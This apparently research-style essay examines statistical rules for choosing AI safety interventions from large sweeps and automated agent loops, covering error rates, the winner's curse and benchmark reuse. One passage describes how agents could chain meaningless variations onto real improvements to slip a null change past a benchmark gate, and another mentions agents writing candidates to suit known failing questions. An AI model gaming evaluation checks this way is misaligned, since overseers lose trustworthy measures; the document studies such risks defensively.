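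A lab can limit manipulation by fixing the prior and the adoption cost before the sweep, using earlier sweeps of similar interventions. It can also report break-even costs. The six-point candidate is worth adopting at any cost below 0.6 points if true effects have a standard deviation of 1 point, and at any cost below 3 points if the standard deviation is 3. Two people who disagree about which standard deviation is right would both adopt the candidate if they agreed that adoption costs 0.2 points. If they agreed that it costs 1 point, they would disagree about adopting it, and the lab should probably retest.

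A lab that only partly trusts its prior can use Epanomeritakis and Viviano's method to blend the Bayes and minimax rules when choosing whether to decide now or test again. The lab picks a weight between 0 and 1. At a weight of one half, the blend keeps at least half of the Bayes rule's advantage over the minimax rule if the prior is right, and has at most half of the Bayes rule's extra worst-case regret if the prior is wrong.

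The loss is harder to settle than the prior because a lab can't estimate it from past data. Sudijono and colleagues found costs hard to measure even at a company with a commercial goal, partly because each added feature makes the whole system more complicated. A safety lab must also decide how many points of honesty are worth one point of resistance to misuse, and its staff may never agree. The lab can still check whether the decision changes across the range of trade-offs they favour.

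Minimising expected loss doesn't help much if whoever supplies the inputs gains from adoption and knows more about the candidate intervention than the decision-maker. Tetenov (2012), in *Statistical hypothesis testing and private information*, shows that a fixed significance test can be a sensible rule in this situation, provided that proposers must pay for their own data.

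## Why adopting one winner differs from adopting a batch

Labs often adopt only one candidate from a sweep. A model may have room for only one system prompt, two methods may replace the same stage of training, or the lab may have enough compute for only one full-scale run. Benjamini and Hochberg left such choices to familywise control. A single winner needs different treatment from a batch, but the reasons are easy to confuse, and some of them justify accepting weaker evidence.

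### One adoption, one error rate

Suppose a lab's rule never adopts more than one candidate, so that R, the number of adoptions, is 0 or 1. If R is 0, the FDR counts the false share as zero, and V, the number of false adoptions, is also zero. If R is 1, the false share V/R is just V, which is 1 if the winner is null and 0 if it works. The false share therefore equals V in every sweep, and

FDR = E(V) = P(V ≥ 1) = FWER.

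When a rule can adopt more than one candidate, the FDR can be lower than the FWER. The gap comes entirely from sweeps in which the lab adopts null and working candidates together. A lab that adopts only one winner can't do this, so the two rates are equal and it doesn't have to choose between them.

The number they share is not the chance that an adopted winner is null, because it averages over all sweeps, including those in which the lab adopts nothing. A lab that has just adopted something needs

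P(winner is null, given that the lab adopted it) = FWER / P(R = 1).

The table shows how much the two can differ. Each row is a sweep of 150 candidates. A working candidate has a true effect of 2.49 standard errors, as before, but the number that work varies between rows. The second column is for a lab that always adopts the top-ranked candidate. The other columns are for a lab that adopts it only if it meets Bonferroni's threshold of 0.00033.

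| Candidates that work | Top candidate is null | Lab adopts it under Bonferroni | False adoption (FWER and FDR) | Null, given adoption |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | 1% | 95% | 0.7% | 0.8% |
| 5 | 9% | 65% | 2.5% | 3.8% |
| 1 | 56% | 22% | 4.2% | 19% |
| 0 | 100% | 4.9% | 4.9% | 100% |

Bonferroni keeps the chance of a false adoption below 5% in every row. But when only one candidate works, the lab adopts something in 22% of sweeps, and the winner is null in 19% of those sweeps. The lab doesn't know which row applies, so it can't use the error rate to calculate the chance that its winner is null without estimating how many candidates work.

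### The top candidate and the rest of the list

In the main sweep, with 15 working candidates, 36% of the candidates that pass an unadjusted 5% test are null, yet the top-ranked candidate is null only 1% of the time. To come first, a null candidate has to beat all 15 working ones. The best of 135 null candidates has an estimate about 2.6 standard errors above zero on average, while the best of the 15 working candidates is at about 4.2. With φ and Φ for the density and cumulative probability of a standard normal variable, the exact chance is

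P(top candidate is null) = ∫ 135 φ(x) Φ(x)¹³⁴ Φ(x − 2.49)¹⁵ dx ≈ 0.01.

The integral adds up, over every score x, the chance that one null candidate scores x while the other 134 null candidates and all the working candidates score lower.

If only one of the 150 candidates works, it has to beat all 149 null candidates to rank first. The highest null estimate averages about 2.65 standard errors, slightly above the working candidate's true effect, so the top candidate is null 56% of the time.

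The number of candidates tested matters much less than the share that work. If a lab tests ten candidates and one works, the top-scoring candidate is null 19% of the time. Testing 150 candidates with the same share working lowers this to 1%, because a null candidate is less likely to outscore the best of 15 working ones. Adding 140 null candidates to the original ten instead raises it from 19% to 56%. *Assessing the Probability that a Finding Is Genuine* reports the same pattern in simulated genetic studies, where raising the number of tests from 10 to 10,000 while keeping the share of real effects fixed lowered the proportion of spurious results among any given number of top hits.

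A lab might instead run Benjamini-Hochberg at 10% and then choose one candidate from the list. Soloff and colleagues point out that the false discovery rate (FDR) is the chance that a randomly selected discovery is null, so the list's rate applies only if the lab picks at random. In the main sweep, the chance that the chosen candidate is null is 9% if the lab picks at random, about 1% if it takes the top candidate, and about 25% if it takes one that barely passed.

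The risk can be higher still if the lab chooses for another reason. For example, it might adopt the candidate that is cheapest to deploy, and interventions that do nothing tend to be cheap because they change little. In the worst case, the lab picks a null candidate whenever the list contains one, which happens in about half of all sweeps.

That worst case is the list's FWER. A lab that wants to choose freely from a list therefore has good reason to control the FWER when making it, because the chance that the lab chooses a null candidate is then at most α, however it chooses.

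### One large bet or many small ones

Adopting a batch of interventions, unlike adopting a single winner, spreads the risk that an intervention has no effect. Suppose each candidate has a 25% chance of having no effect, independently of the others. A lab can adopt 20 candidates that each bring one unit of benefit if they work, or one candidate that brings 20 units if it works. Both plans bring 15 units on average, but the single candidate brings nothing 25% of the time, while the batch brings fewer than 10 units only 0.4% of the time.

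If the value of a gain is proportional to its size, the lab should be indifferent between the plans. If each further unit is worth less than the one before (a concave utility function), the batch is better. For example, if value is the square root of the total gain, the single bet is worth as much as a guaranteed 11.3 units, and the batch as much as a guaranteed 14.9.

This is a reason to ask for stronger evidence before relying on one safeguard than before adding one of many small changes to a recipe. It applies no matter how many candidates the lab tested. But it matters little when the winner is itself a small change, because almost any smooth utility function is nearly linear over a short distance.

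The averaging also requires the candidates to fail independently. If the benchmark doesn't track safety, all 20 may be useless, and adopting them all doesn't spread the risk as the lab thinks it does. A batch is also riskier than a single winner when the lab claims that "all our safeguards work", because each extra adoption adds a way for the claim to be false.

### Candidates that exclude one another

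When a lab can adopt any number of interventions, it only has to compare each one with the incumbent. If adopting one rules out another, the lab also has to compare them with each other.

The six-point and two-point candidates from the discussion of sign errors have the same p-value, but their expected true gains are 0.6 points and 1 point, respectively. If adoption is free, a lab that can use both should adopt both. If it can use only one, it should adopt the two-point candidate, which has a 63% chance of being better.

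A lab that chose the larger measured gain would give up 0.4 points on average. None of the three error rates would count this as a mistake, because they compare candidates only with the incumbent or a fixed margin. If the first candidate is an improvement, adopting it counts as a true discovery even when a better one was available. Regret includes the difference between the two, so it is the more natural measure when only one candidate can be adopted.

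### When the lab has to choose something

Sometimes a lab can't keep its current intervention, for example because a supplier has withdrawn the filter the lab was using. The lab then has to pick a replacement, and if two are equally good, it loses nothing by picking either. It therefore doesn't need to test whether one is significantly better than the other.

The French statisticians Daniel Schwartz and Joseph Lellouch made this argument for medicine in 1967, as *Conceptualizing two types of randomized control trials* recounts. They considered trials meant to choose between two treatments for ordinary patients. A type I error in such a trial means preferring one of two equal treatments, which harms nobody, so they let its rate rise to 100% and controlled only the error of recommending the worse treatment.

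Choosing whichever treatment does better in a trial, without a significance test, requires less than half as many patients. A conventional trial with a two-sided 5% test and 80% power needs enough patients to make the true difference 2.80 standard errors. Limiting the chance of picking the worse treatment to 5% requires only 1.645 standard errors, which takes about 35% as many patients. The method never caught on in clinical trials, perhaps because most are run by companies that need to convince a regulator that their drug is superior.

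Cancer researchers adopted a similar idea for early trials. *Screened selection design for randomised phase II oncology trials* (Yap, Pettitt and Billingham, 2013) describes the selection design that Simon, Wittes and Ellenberg proposed in 1985. Doctors assign the same number of patients to each treatment, then test the treatment with the highest response rate in a larger trial. The design is meant to give a high probability of correct selection, which is the chance of picking the best treatment when it is better by a stated amount. With 29 patients per treatment, that probability is 90% for two treatments with true response rates of 20% and 35%.

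The design always picks a winner, even if no treatment works. Yap and colleagues were planning a leukaemia trial in which doctors could decline both new treatments, so they added a screen. The screen first tests each treatment on 14 patients and drops it if none responds. Otherwise it tests the treatment on 15 more, and the treatment counts as active if at least two of the 29 respond. Doctors then choose the better of the active treatments.

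In simulations, the screen prevented nearly all useless selections and only slightly reduced the chance of picking the better treatment. When both treatments had a true response rate of 1%, about what palliative care achieves, the screened design picked neither 95% of the time. When the rates were 20% and 35%, it picked the better treatment 90% of the time, as often as the original design. The main drop, from 99.7% without the screen to 95% with it, came when the rates were 1% and 20%.

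In another version, doctors automatically choose the leader only if it is at least 5 percentage points ahead. Otherwise, they can consider side effects. This rule left the decision open 36% of the time when both true rates were 20%. It also lowered the chance of correct selection from 90% to about 81% when the true rates were 20% and 35%. A safety lab could use the same rule and decide near-ties on guardrail results.

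A lab can usually keep its current approach instead of adopting a new safety intervention, so it needs to screen candidates as well as rank them. The screen can be loose if adoption takes few resources and can be reversed.

A lab can also use the probability of correct selection to decide how large its benchmark should be. If one of 150 candidates works, the lab selects it 44% of the time with 200 questions. Raising that to 90% requires the true effect to be about 4.04 standard errors, which takes roughly 530 questions per candidate if the noise comes from the questions.

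A lab can use fewer test questions by choosing an intervention in stages. *Treatment selection in multi-arm multi-stage designs* simulates a trial of treatments for severe bleeding after childbirth, in which researchers pick the most promising treatment early and test it further. When they chose after collecting 11% of the planned information, the probability of correct selection was 0.82, power was 0.73 and the family-wise error rate (FWER) was 0.023. Waiting until 17% raised these to 0.88, 0.78 and 0.025. The paper reports all three figures because a trial can choose the right treatment and still fail to show that it works.

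### The winner's curse

A lab can choose the right candidate and still greatly overestimate how well it works. As Andrews, Kitagawa and McCloskey (2024) explain in *Inference on Winners*, a decision-maker is more likely to select an option when they overestimate it. If none of the 150 candidates had any effect, the highest estimate would average about 2.65 standard errors above zero. With a standard error of 3.5 points, that is an apparent gain of 9.3 points, more than the 8.7 points a working intervention adds.

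This effect grows slowly with the number of candidates. On average, the best of three null candidates scores 0.85 standard errors above zero, the best of 30 scores 2.04, and the best of 1,601 (the number of methods in the Anthropic experiments) would score about 3.4.

Decision analysts call the same phenomenon the optimizer's curse, a name James Smith and Robert Winkler gave it in 2006. In their example, a decision-maker picks the option with the highest of three estimates, each with a standard error of 1. When the options are equally good, the winner's estimate exceeds its true value by 0.85 on average, a gap called the expected disappointment. When each option is 1 standard error better than the next, the decision-maker picks the best one 73% of the time, but the expected disappointment is still 0.54. At a separation of 3 standard errors, it falls to 0.07. The original paper's figures understated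 the disappointment, giving 0.22 instead of 0.54, for example, and Smith and Winkler (2007) corrected them.

Gelman, in *The optimizer's curse* (2026), explains that the curse makes naive estimates of what the optimizer's decisions will achieve too optimistic, and stresses that this doesn't mean the decisions are bad. The same bias appears in the setting he has studied, many separate choices between two options, which is closer to adopting a batch than to picking one winner.

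In the main sweep, the top candidate is much more likely to have a real effect than a typical member of the batch, but its measured gain is much more exaggerated. The candidates adopted under an unadjusted 5% test have an average measured gain of 9 points and an average true gain of 5.6, an overstatement of 3.4 points. The top candidate has an average measured gain of 14.8 points and an average true gain of 8.6, an overstatement of 6.2 points.

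### Picking the winner and stating its effect

Berman, Zhang and Zhao (2026), in *Valuing Winners*, separate two things that people call the winner's curse:

- The selective winner's curse is the winner's estimate minus the winner's own true value.
- The global winner's curse is the winner's estimate minus the true value of the best candidate, which may be a different one.

Subtracting one from the other cancels the estimate and leaves the true value of the best candidate minus the true value of the winner, which is the regret:

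selective winner's curse − global winner's curse = regret.

The next table applies this identity to a lab that always adopts the top candidate of 150. All figures are averages in percentage points.

| | 15 candidates work | 1 candidate works | None works |
|---|---|---|---|
| Winner's measured gain | 14.8 | 10.5 | 9.3 |
| Winner's true gain | 8.6 | 3.9 | 0 |
| Best candidate's true gain | 8.7 | 8.7 | 0 |
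| Selective winner's curse | 6.2 | 6.6 | 9.3 |
| Global winner's curse | 6.1 | 1.8 | 9.3 |
| Regret | 0.1 | 4.8 | 0 |

When one candidate works, the measured gain of 10.5 points is a fairly good estimate of the best candidate's true gain, but a very poor estimate of the adopted candidate's, because the lab adopts a null candidate more than half the time. When no candidate works, the lab has no regret because every choice was equally useless, but it overestimates the gain by 9.3 points.

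Regret depends only on which candidate the lab picks. If all the estimates have the same standard error, shrinking them by a common factor doesn't change their order, so the lab can pick the winner from the raw scores. Berman and colleagues call this the plug-in approach. They compared it with several corrections in simulations of two treatments, with 20 to 100 people in total and 20,000 runs per setting. The plug-in approach had the lowest regret whenever the treatments differed.

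Some corrections for bias in the winner's estimated effect make the choice of winner worse. Sample splitting uses half the data to pick a winner and the other half to estimate its effect. This removes the bias, but the winner is chosen on noisier scores. If a lab did this in the main sweep, choosing on 100 questions instead of 200, the chance that its winner was null would rise from 1% to nearly 10%. If only one candidate worked, the chance would rise from 56% to 79%.

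No method was best at estimating the winner's effect in every case. When the treatments were similar, cross-fitting had the least bias. It splits the data in half, picks a winner on each half, estimates that winner's effect on the other half, and averages the two estimates. When the treatments differed greatly, the raw estimate was best, because the winner's curse was already small and any correction added noise. The researchers also simulated tests with up to ten treatments. They used data from the testing company Optimizely to set the effects, and about 82% of the effects were null. The plug-in choice again had the lowest regret, while cross-fitting or shrinkage gave less biased estimates.

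Choosing and estimating are harder to separate when the lab could keep the incumbent, which Berman and colleagues call the champion-challenger case. The lab then has to know whether the winner's gain is large enough to justify adoption. Suppose the gain must exceed 5 points. In the sweep where one candidate works, the winner's average gain appears to exceed that minimum by 5.5 points but really falls 1.1 points short. So the lab can rank its candidates by raw scores, but it should compare the winner with the incumbent using a corrected score.

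The best way to correct the winner's estimated effect is usually to choose the winner on all the data and then measure it again on fresh questions, with a new training run if training adds noise. The new estimate is unbiased, and the choice of winner is as good as before. With 600 questions, the new estimate's standard error is about 2 percentage points. Measuring one candidate again takes little computing compared with testing 150.

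### Intervals for a winner's true effect

If a lab can't collect new data, the simplest way to state the winner's effect from the original results is to widen every candidate's confidence interval until all 150 are likely to be right together. The winner's interval is then likely to be right whichever candidate wins. Under Bonferroni, a 95% interval in the main sweep extends 12.6 points to each side of the estimate, compared with 6.9 without adjustment. A winner with a measured gain of 14.8 points would have an interval from about 2 to 27.

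Most of that width comes from correcting for candidates that had no real chance of winning. *A Flexible Defense Against the Winner's Curse* (Zrnic and Fithian, 2024) proposes the zoom correction, which adjusts mainly for the winner's close competitors. When the winner is far ahead, the interval is almost the same as an ordinary one. The method works under any dependence between the errors, so it suits a sweep in which all candidates are compared with the same incumbent on the same questions. It also extends to the top few candidates.

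In *Infer-and-widen, or not?*, Perry, Xu and colleagues (2024) object to centring the interval on the winner's estimate. That estimate is biased upwards, so a symmetric interval has to be wide enough to compensate for the bias. In their simulations, even the narrowest possible symmetric interval was wider on average than one that accounted for the selection directly. The zoom correction partly avoids this problem because its interval extends further below the estimate than above it.

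Andrews and colleagues correct the winner's measured gain more directly, by accounting for the fact that it had to exceed the runner-up's. With independent normal errors, the winner's measured gain then has a normal distribution cut off below the runner-up's. The corrected estimate is the true effect that would make the observed gain the median of that distribution. If the winner's measured gain is 14.7 points and the runner-up's is 9.5, the corrected estimate is about 14.3. If the runner-up's is 13, the corrected estimate is about 11. But if the runner-up's is 14.35, the corrected estimate is −9, which is implausible.

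This instability is the main weakness of the conditional method. Zrnic and Fithian note that its intervals are infinitely long on average, because near-ties can make them extremely wide. Andrews and colleagues therefore offer a hybrid that uses a simultaneous interval to limit how wide the conditional one can get.

The hybrid gives up part of the guarantee. Bakshi, Gao and colleagues (2026) explain in *Flexible Inference for Winners with Conditional Validity* that simultaneous methods guarantee accuracy only on average over the candidates that might have won. That is enough for a lab that wants to know how well the winners of its sweeps generally perform. But if the lab wants to claim that a particular method works, and noticed that method only because it won, the lab needs intervals that are accurate given that this method won.

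Bakshi and colleagues obtain such intervals by adding a little randomness to the choice, with higher-scoring candidates more likely to be selected. The lab sets in advance how much it is willing to lose by not always taking the top score. Close competitors then widen the intervals less, because the winner's score no longer has to exceed the runner-up's. In one simulation, the standard conditional intervals were about six times as long as theirs, and the randomised choice was nearly as good as taking the top scores. A lab may still find it hard to explain why it chose a safeguard partly at random.

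### What a wrong prior does to the maximum

A lab with the right prior needs none of these adjustments, because the shrunken estimate stays correct even for the candidate with the highest score. In the noisy sweep, true effects have a standard deviation of 1 point and estimates have a standard error of 3, so the best of 150 measured gains is about 8.4 points on average. The formula shrinks that to 0.84 points, which is the winner's average true effect.

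If the prior is too wide, the correction removes only part of the exaggeration. A lab that thought true effects had a standard deviation of 2 points would expect 2.6 points from the same winner, three times the right figure. The error is much smaller for a typical candidate, whose estimate is closer to zero, so a mistake in the prior's width matters most when the lab picks the candidate with the highest estimate.

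The same mistake can also change which candidate wins if some estimates are noisier than others. In the earlier comparison, the candidate with a gain of 2 points and a standard error of 1 is a better choice than the one with a gain of 6 and a standard error of 3 only if true effects have a standard deviation below about 1.7 points. A lab that believed the standard deviation was 3 would expect 3 points from the noisier candidate and 1.8 from the other, and would choose the noisier one. A prior that is too wide therefore favours candidates measured less precisely, so picking a winner does need a correction when standard errors differ.

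A prior with the wrong shape can cause the opposite error. In the main sweep, most candidates have no effect and a few add 8.7 points. If the lab fitted a normal prior with the same mean and variance, it would shrink the top candidate's measured gain from 14.8 points to 5.9, although the true gain averages 8.6. If adoption required an expected gain of at least 7 points, the lab would keep the incumbent and miss an intervention that was almost certainly worth adopting. Berman and colleagues also warn that shrinkage can underestimate an option that is far better than the rest.

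## When each adopted change becomes the next baseline

Agents that improve a system automatically often work in rounds. In each round they propose a few changes, the lab adopts at most one, and the agents build the next candidates on the resulting system. After 200 rounds the lab may have adopted a dozen changes and compared each only with the version just before it.

Each round picks one winner, but the lab cares about the final system. Its total gain over the starting system is the sum of the true gains at each adoption, so in that respect a chain of adoptions resembles a batch. Suppose a lab tests the 150 candidates of the noisy sweep one at a time, each on fresh questions against the current system. If no candidate's effect depends on earlier adoptions, the expected total gain is the same as for the batch, so adopting on any positive estimate still gains more than using a 5% threshold.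 The looser rule also has a lower chance of leaving the final system worse than the first one, about 1% compared with 3%, because good and bad luck average out better over its 75 adoptions than over the nine made under the 5% threshold.

Holm's procedure and Benjamini-Hochberg both start by sorting all the p-values in a batch. In a chain, the lab decides on each candidate before the later ones exist, and those later candidates depend on what it has already adopted. Whether a candidate is null also depends on the current baseline, since a change that would have improved the first version may add nothing to the tenth.

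### Whether a false adoption does lasting damage

A falsely adopted change that has no effect leaves the next baseline as good as the last, but one that lowers the score by a point keeps every later version a point lower until another change makes up for it. Removing the harmful change is a real one-point improvement, which the agents can find like any other. The damage lasts if they never try removing it, or if they have built so much on it that they can't remove it easily.

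Missed improvements also carry forward. If the lab rejects a change worth one point, every later version is a point worse than it could have been, unless the agents propose the change again. So the persistence of errors does not by itself justify a stricter threshold, because it makes both kinds of error more harmful.

*PACE* (ZayxShawn, 2026) measured the damage in small language models (0.5 to 3 billion parameters) while another model repeatedly edited their instructions. The simplest rule kept any edit that raised the score on 40 maths problems. When no large improvement was available, this rule adopted 13 to 21 edits per run, and 72 to 100% of them brought no gain on fresh problems. The smallest model lost 4.9 percentage points of accuracy, while the largest lost nothing overall even though none of its adopted edits brought a gain. These figures are rough because there were only three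 runs per model, but they suggest that repeatedly adopting such edits can do lasting damage, though it often does not.

In a second experiment, ZayxShawn planted a harmful instruction that the editing model could remove. For the largest model, the simple rule gained 54 points on average, with a standard deviation of 30 between runs. A stricter rule, which adopted an edit only when its e-value reached 20, gained 74 points with a standard deviation of 4. The difference in averages is within the noise of five runs, so the smaller variation between runs is better evidence for the stricter rule. When the planted instruction was milder, the simple rule gained 18 points and the stricter rule gained 14.

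### One benchmark for a whole run

Most automated loops score every candidate on the same benchmark. If agents see which questions the current version fails, they can write the next candidate to suit those questions. An ordinary p-value assumes that nobody used the test questions to design the candidate, and Bonferroni's method doesn't correct for violations of that assumption.

Sun and colleagues deal with this in a method called REUSE by telling the agents only which candidate the lab adopted in each round, if any. All that the agents learn from the benchmark is then contained in a list of decisions, and the lab can count the possible lists. Suppose there are K candidates per round and the lab has made p adoptions before round t. Those adoptions could have happened in C(t − 1, p) different sets of rounds, where C(n, p) is the number of ways to choose p items from n, and the winners could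 have been any of Kᵖ combinations. Given any one list, the next incumbent and candidates no longer depend on the benchmark, so an ordinary test of each candidate is valid. The lab corrects for every test that could have arisen under any list, giving each candidate an error budget of

δ = α × w × v / (C(t − 1, p) × Kᵖ⁺¹),

with w = 1/(t(t + 1)) and v = 1/((p + 1)(p + 2)).

The weights w sum to 1 over all rounds, and the weights v sum to 1 over all possible numbers of adoptions. The extra factor of K accounts for the choice among candidates in the current round. By Boole's inequality, the chance of any false adoption in the whole run is at most α, however long the run lasts.

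The budget shrinks very quickly. With eight candidates per round and α at 5%, each candidate gets 0.0016 in the first round. In round 100, after three adoptions, each gets about 4 × 10⁻¹⁶. A lab can avoid most of this shrinkage by using separate development data to pick one candidate before it uses the benchmark. K is then 1, and only rounds that use the benchmark need to count. A fourth test after three adoptions would have a budget of 0.000125, about four times Bonferroni's threshold for 1,600 tests.

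Some tightening of the adoption threshold is unavoidable. Sun and colleagues prove that, for a broad class of threshold rules, even agents who see only the adoption decisions can force a false adoption if the threshold rises too slowly. The agents attach a meaningless variation to each of many small real improvements and note which improvements the lab adopts. The variations attached to the adopted improvements tend to be ones that happen to score well on the benchmark. Combining these variations gives a candidate with a high score but no true effect.

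### The results over 200 rounds

Sun and colleagues tested REUSE on a program that predicts the type of forest on a plot of land from a table of measurements. A small language model proposed up to eight changes in each of 200 rounds. The researchers made 30 runs with a benchmark of 2,000 items and 30 with one of 10,000. They measured true gains on 50,000 separate examples and counted an adoption as false if it brought no gain there. The table gives the average final gain in percentage points, the average adoptions per run, and the total false adoptions in 30 runs.

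| Rule | Gain, 2,000 items | Adoptions | False | Gain, 10,000 items | Adoptions | False |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best of eight, uncorrected | 7.04 | 13.0 | 75 | 7.19 | 14.2 | 71 |
| 5% test on each candidate | 6.45 | 6.4 | 4 | 7.23 | 8.1 | 3 |
| Bonferroni for 1,600 tests | 2.35 | 1.3 | 0 | 6.90 | 6.5 | 0 |
| REUSE | 7.02 | 3.2 | 0 | 7.19 | 5.9 | 0 |

With 2,000 items, 19% of the uncorrected adoptions were false, yet the final programs were as good as those from REUSE. The false adoptions were mostly harmless because they were small. The worst one lost 0.9 points, while the runs gained about 7 overall. The ten uncorrected runs with a single false adoption gained 7.26 points on average, only slightly more than the 6.98 gained by the four with five or more.

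Being too strict did far more harm. Under the Bonferroni rule with 2,000 items, ten of the 30 runs adopted nothing in 200 rounds. Increasing the benchmark to 10,000 items removed most of this harm, leaving the Bonferroni rule only about 0.3 points behind the uncorrected rule.

The comparison between REUSE and Bonferroni doesn't isolate the effect of the two error budgets. Only REUSE screened candidates on 20,000 development examples before submitting them, and in a later set of ten runs it used the benchmark only about four times per run. A version that tested one candidate in every round also made no false adoptions, but it averaged 1.0 adoptions per run with 2,000 items and 3.3 with 10,000, fewer than Bonferroni. REUSE's progress therefore probably came more from the screening than from the formula for the budget. A Bonferroni rule with the same screening and a small fixed number of tests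 might have done about as well.

In another experiment, the researchers weakened the screening and removed the final test. Ten runs produced six false adoptions, and the worst adoption lost 0.56 points, but the final gains did not differ significantly from those with the test.

The task may hide differences between rules. No run under any rule except REUSE gained more than 7.44 points, and many gained almost that much, which suggests that most searches reached the same plateau. However, four REUSE runs with 2,000 items gained about 10 points.

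REUSE also gives a lower limit on the total gain. With 2,000 items, adding up a cautious estimate for each adoption gave an average limit of only 0.92 points, because each step has its own margin of error. Comparing the final program directly with the first one gave 3.10. A lab that wants to know whether a whole run helped should therefore use the direct comparison.

### Fresh evidence for every candidate

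A lab that can collect new test data for each candidate doesn't need to count decision histories. *Evidence-Gated Research* (Guo, 2026) describes a rule for this case. The lab fixes the candidate before looking at the data used to decide whether to adopt it. It then tests the candidate against the incumbent in every environment it has declared in advance, such as a development benchmark and a separate audit. In each environment it calculates an e-value against the claim that the gain is no larger than a stated margin, and it keeps the smallest. The smallest e-value can't exceed the one from any environment where the claim is true, so a large value is valid evidence that the candidate beats the incumbent by more than the margin in every declared environment.

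The lab adopts candidate t if this e-value is at least

1/(αγ(R + 1)) to control the FDR, or 1/(αγ) to control the FWER.

R is the number of earlier adoptions, and γ is the share of the error budget that the lab has set aside for candidate t. The shares add up to at most 1. Suppose a lab plans 500 tests, divides the budget equally and sets α at 10%. Every candidate then needs an e-value of 5,000 under the FWER rule. The FDR rule also requires 5,000 for the first adoption, but its threshold falls to 500 after nine adoptions. More adoptions lower the threshold, as in Benjamini-Hochberg, but here only earlier ones count.

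Errors accumulate over a long run of separate tests just as they do within one sweep. Guo simulated a stream of 500 candidates, all null, in which the lab used a valid sequential test on each without adjusting for the number of candidates. The chance of at least one false adoption was 0.999. If the tests were independent, an error rate of about 1.4% per candidate would produce this result.

In another simulation of 500 candidates, about 25 (5%) were real improvements. The FDR rule found 61.9% of these (about 15), and the FWER rule found 41.5% (about 10). Two newer FDR methods, e-LORD and e-SAFFRON, each found about 22. The measured FDR was below 0.1% for all four methods, so they were much stricter than necessary. The choice of FDR method affected the number of improvements found more than the choice between the FDR and the FWER.

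Guo's requirement to fix the candidate first is easy to break by accident. In one test, agents had 64 null variants of a candidate. A variant chosen using separate data passed in 0.05% of trials. The rate rose to 3.8% when agents chose the variant with the best decision data and reused that data for the test. Collecting fresh data after the choice lowered it to 0.06%.

Other fields face the same problem when they don't know how many tests they will run. *Online multiple hypothesis testing* discusses STAMPEDE, a prostate cancer trial that keeps adding treatments. The paper's simplest rule is a Bonferroni correction that assumes at most 20 treatments, twice as many as had entered by the end of 2021. *Self-Evolving Agents with Anytime-Valid Certificates* (2026) instead gives each change a shrinking share of one familywise error budget, so it needs no upper limit. It also subtracts an allowance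 from the measured gain, because a deployed change can alter the conditions under which the system is judged.

These methods can be too cautious for a short run. ZayxShawn tested a rule that controls the FDR over a stream of edits. At a 1% target, the rule failed to adopt the planted improvement, which was worth 57 points.

### Whether a stricter rule leaves a better system

Guo also simulated chains of 20 rounds, in which each adopted candidate became the parent of later ones. One feature of the candidates improved results in both development and the audit, while a second improved results in development but worsened them in the audit. An adoption counted as false unless the gain exceeded 0.01 in both development and the audit. The last column is the final system's average audit result, on a scale from 0 to 1.

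| Rule | FDR | Real improvements adopted | Final audit utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Development only, uncorrected | 62% | 91% | 0.493 |
| Development only, FDR control | 62% | 46% | 0.489 |
| Both environments, uncorrected | 3.4% | 87% | 0.705 |
| Both environments, FDR control | 0% | 19% | 0.641 |
| Both environments, FDR control with flexible allocation of test data | 0% | 25% | 0.657 |

The starting system's utility was about 0.55, so both rules that used only development data left the system worse than it was at the start. The adopted changes really did improve the development score, so FDR control didn't prevent this lasting damage, which was caused by the measure rather than by chance.

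Among the rules that checked both environments, the uncorrected rule made more false adoptions than the controlled rules but finished with the best system. The controlled rules achieved only about 60 to 70% of the uncorrected rule's gain over the starting point. Stricter control could remove little error because the uncorrected rule's false share was only 3.4%, and the controlled rules missed at least three quarters of the real improvements. The result might differ if real improvements were much rarer or false adoptions more harmful.

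Cancer researchers have studied the same trade-off in simulated 15-year series of trials, where the treatment that wins one trial becomes the control in the next. In *Taking the long view*, Le Deley, Ballman and colleagues (2012) defined each new treatment by its effect relative to the current control, so a harmful choice also worsened the treatments that came after it. Expected survival was still highest with many small trials and a significance threshold of 20% instead of 2.5%, although the looser threshold raised the chance of ending with a treatment worse than the original.

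That model may be too optimistic about how gains accumulate. Bayar, Le Teuff and colleagues (2015), in *Randomised controlled trial designs in the setting of rare diseases*, therefore gave each new treatment a death rate that didn't depend on the current control. A bad choice then does no further damage once a later treatment replaces it. With 100 patients a year and a median survival of one year, two trials of 650 patients at a 2.5% threshold improved survival by 26.3% on average. Eight trials of 88 patients at a 20% threshold improved it by 48.6%, but the chance of ending with worse survival than at the start rose from 0.16% to 0.82%.

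The best threshold depended on how good new treatments were likely to be. Under the most pessimistic assumption, it was 5%, in four trials of 275 patients, with an average gain of 20.1%. The eight-trial design would have a higher average gain under that assumption, 27.6%, but a 5.98% chance of ending worse. That ruled it out, because the researchers had required the chance of ending worse to stay below 1%.

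In a follow-up, *Interim analysis and treatment selection in time-to-event randomized trials in rare diseases* (2017), Bayar, Le Teuff and colleagues covered 288 scenarios and let trials stop early. For trials of one new treatment against the control, a 20% threshold was best in 46% of the scenarios and a 2.5% threshold was best in 16%. The researchers recommend looser thresholds only for a long series of trials with a large supply of new treatments. Automated agents can meet both conditions if they keep coming up with good ideas.

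Sun and colleagues used a table of forest measurements, and Guo's chains were simulations or small classification tasks, so none of this evidence comes from safety training. In most of these experiments, a false adoption did little harm, and that harm was measured on the same scale as the gains, so later rounds could make up for it. But a safety intervention might weaken a protection that the benchmark doesn't cover. Later rounds would then build on the weaker system, and agents working from the benchmark score would have no reason to reverse the change.

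## Deploying a winner when it may also do harm

Later rounds can't repair a harm that nobody measures, so a lab has to look for side effects before it deploys a winner. Side effects are easy to miss. Chen and colleagues checked every method for lost capability, but the winners may still have lost a good deal of it.

### How the experiments separated searching from testing

The researchers chose ten alignment failures, including deception, sycophancy (agreeing with users who are wrong), jailbreaks (complying with a harmful request in disguise) and prompt injection (obeying instructions hidden in a document). For each failure, they picked a small open model with 2 to 7 billion parameters and plenty of room to improve. Five agents running Claude Opus 4.8 then spent up to 48 hours trying to improve it. An agent would read the literature, propose a training method, train the model for about 30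 minutes on one GPU and submit it to a separate evaluator. The agents shared their scores and code, and proposed 1,601 methods in all.

The researchers used three kinds of safety test:

- Three to five benchmarks per failure gave the score that the agents tried to raise. On each benchmark, the evaluator measured how much of the gap between the untrained model and a perfect score the method had closed, then took the geometric mean. A method that left any benchmark at or below its starting point scored zero.
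- The agents never saw a further benchmark, which the researchers used to choose one method from among the leaders.
- The final test was Petri, a tool in which one model invents conversations to draw out bad behaviour in another and a judge rates the worst of it from 1 to 10. In the main experiments, nobody used Petri's results to choose anything.

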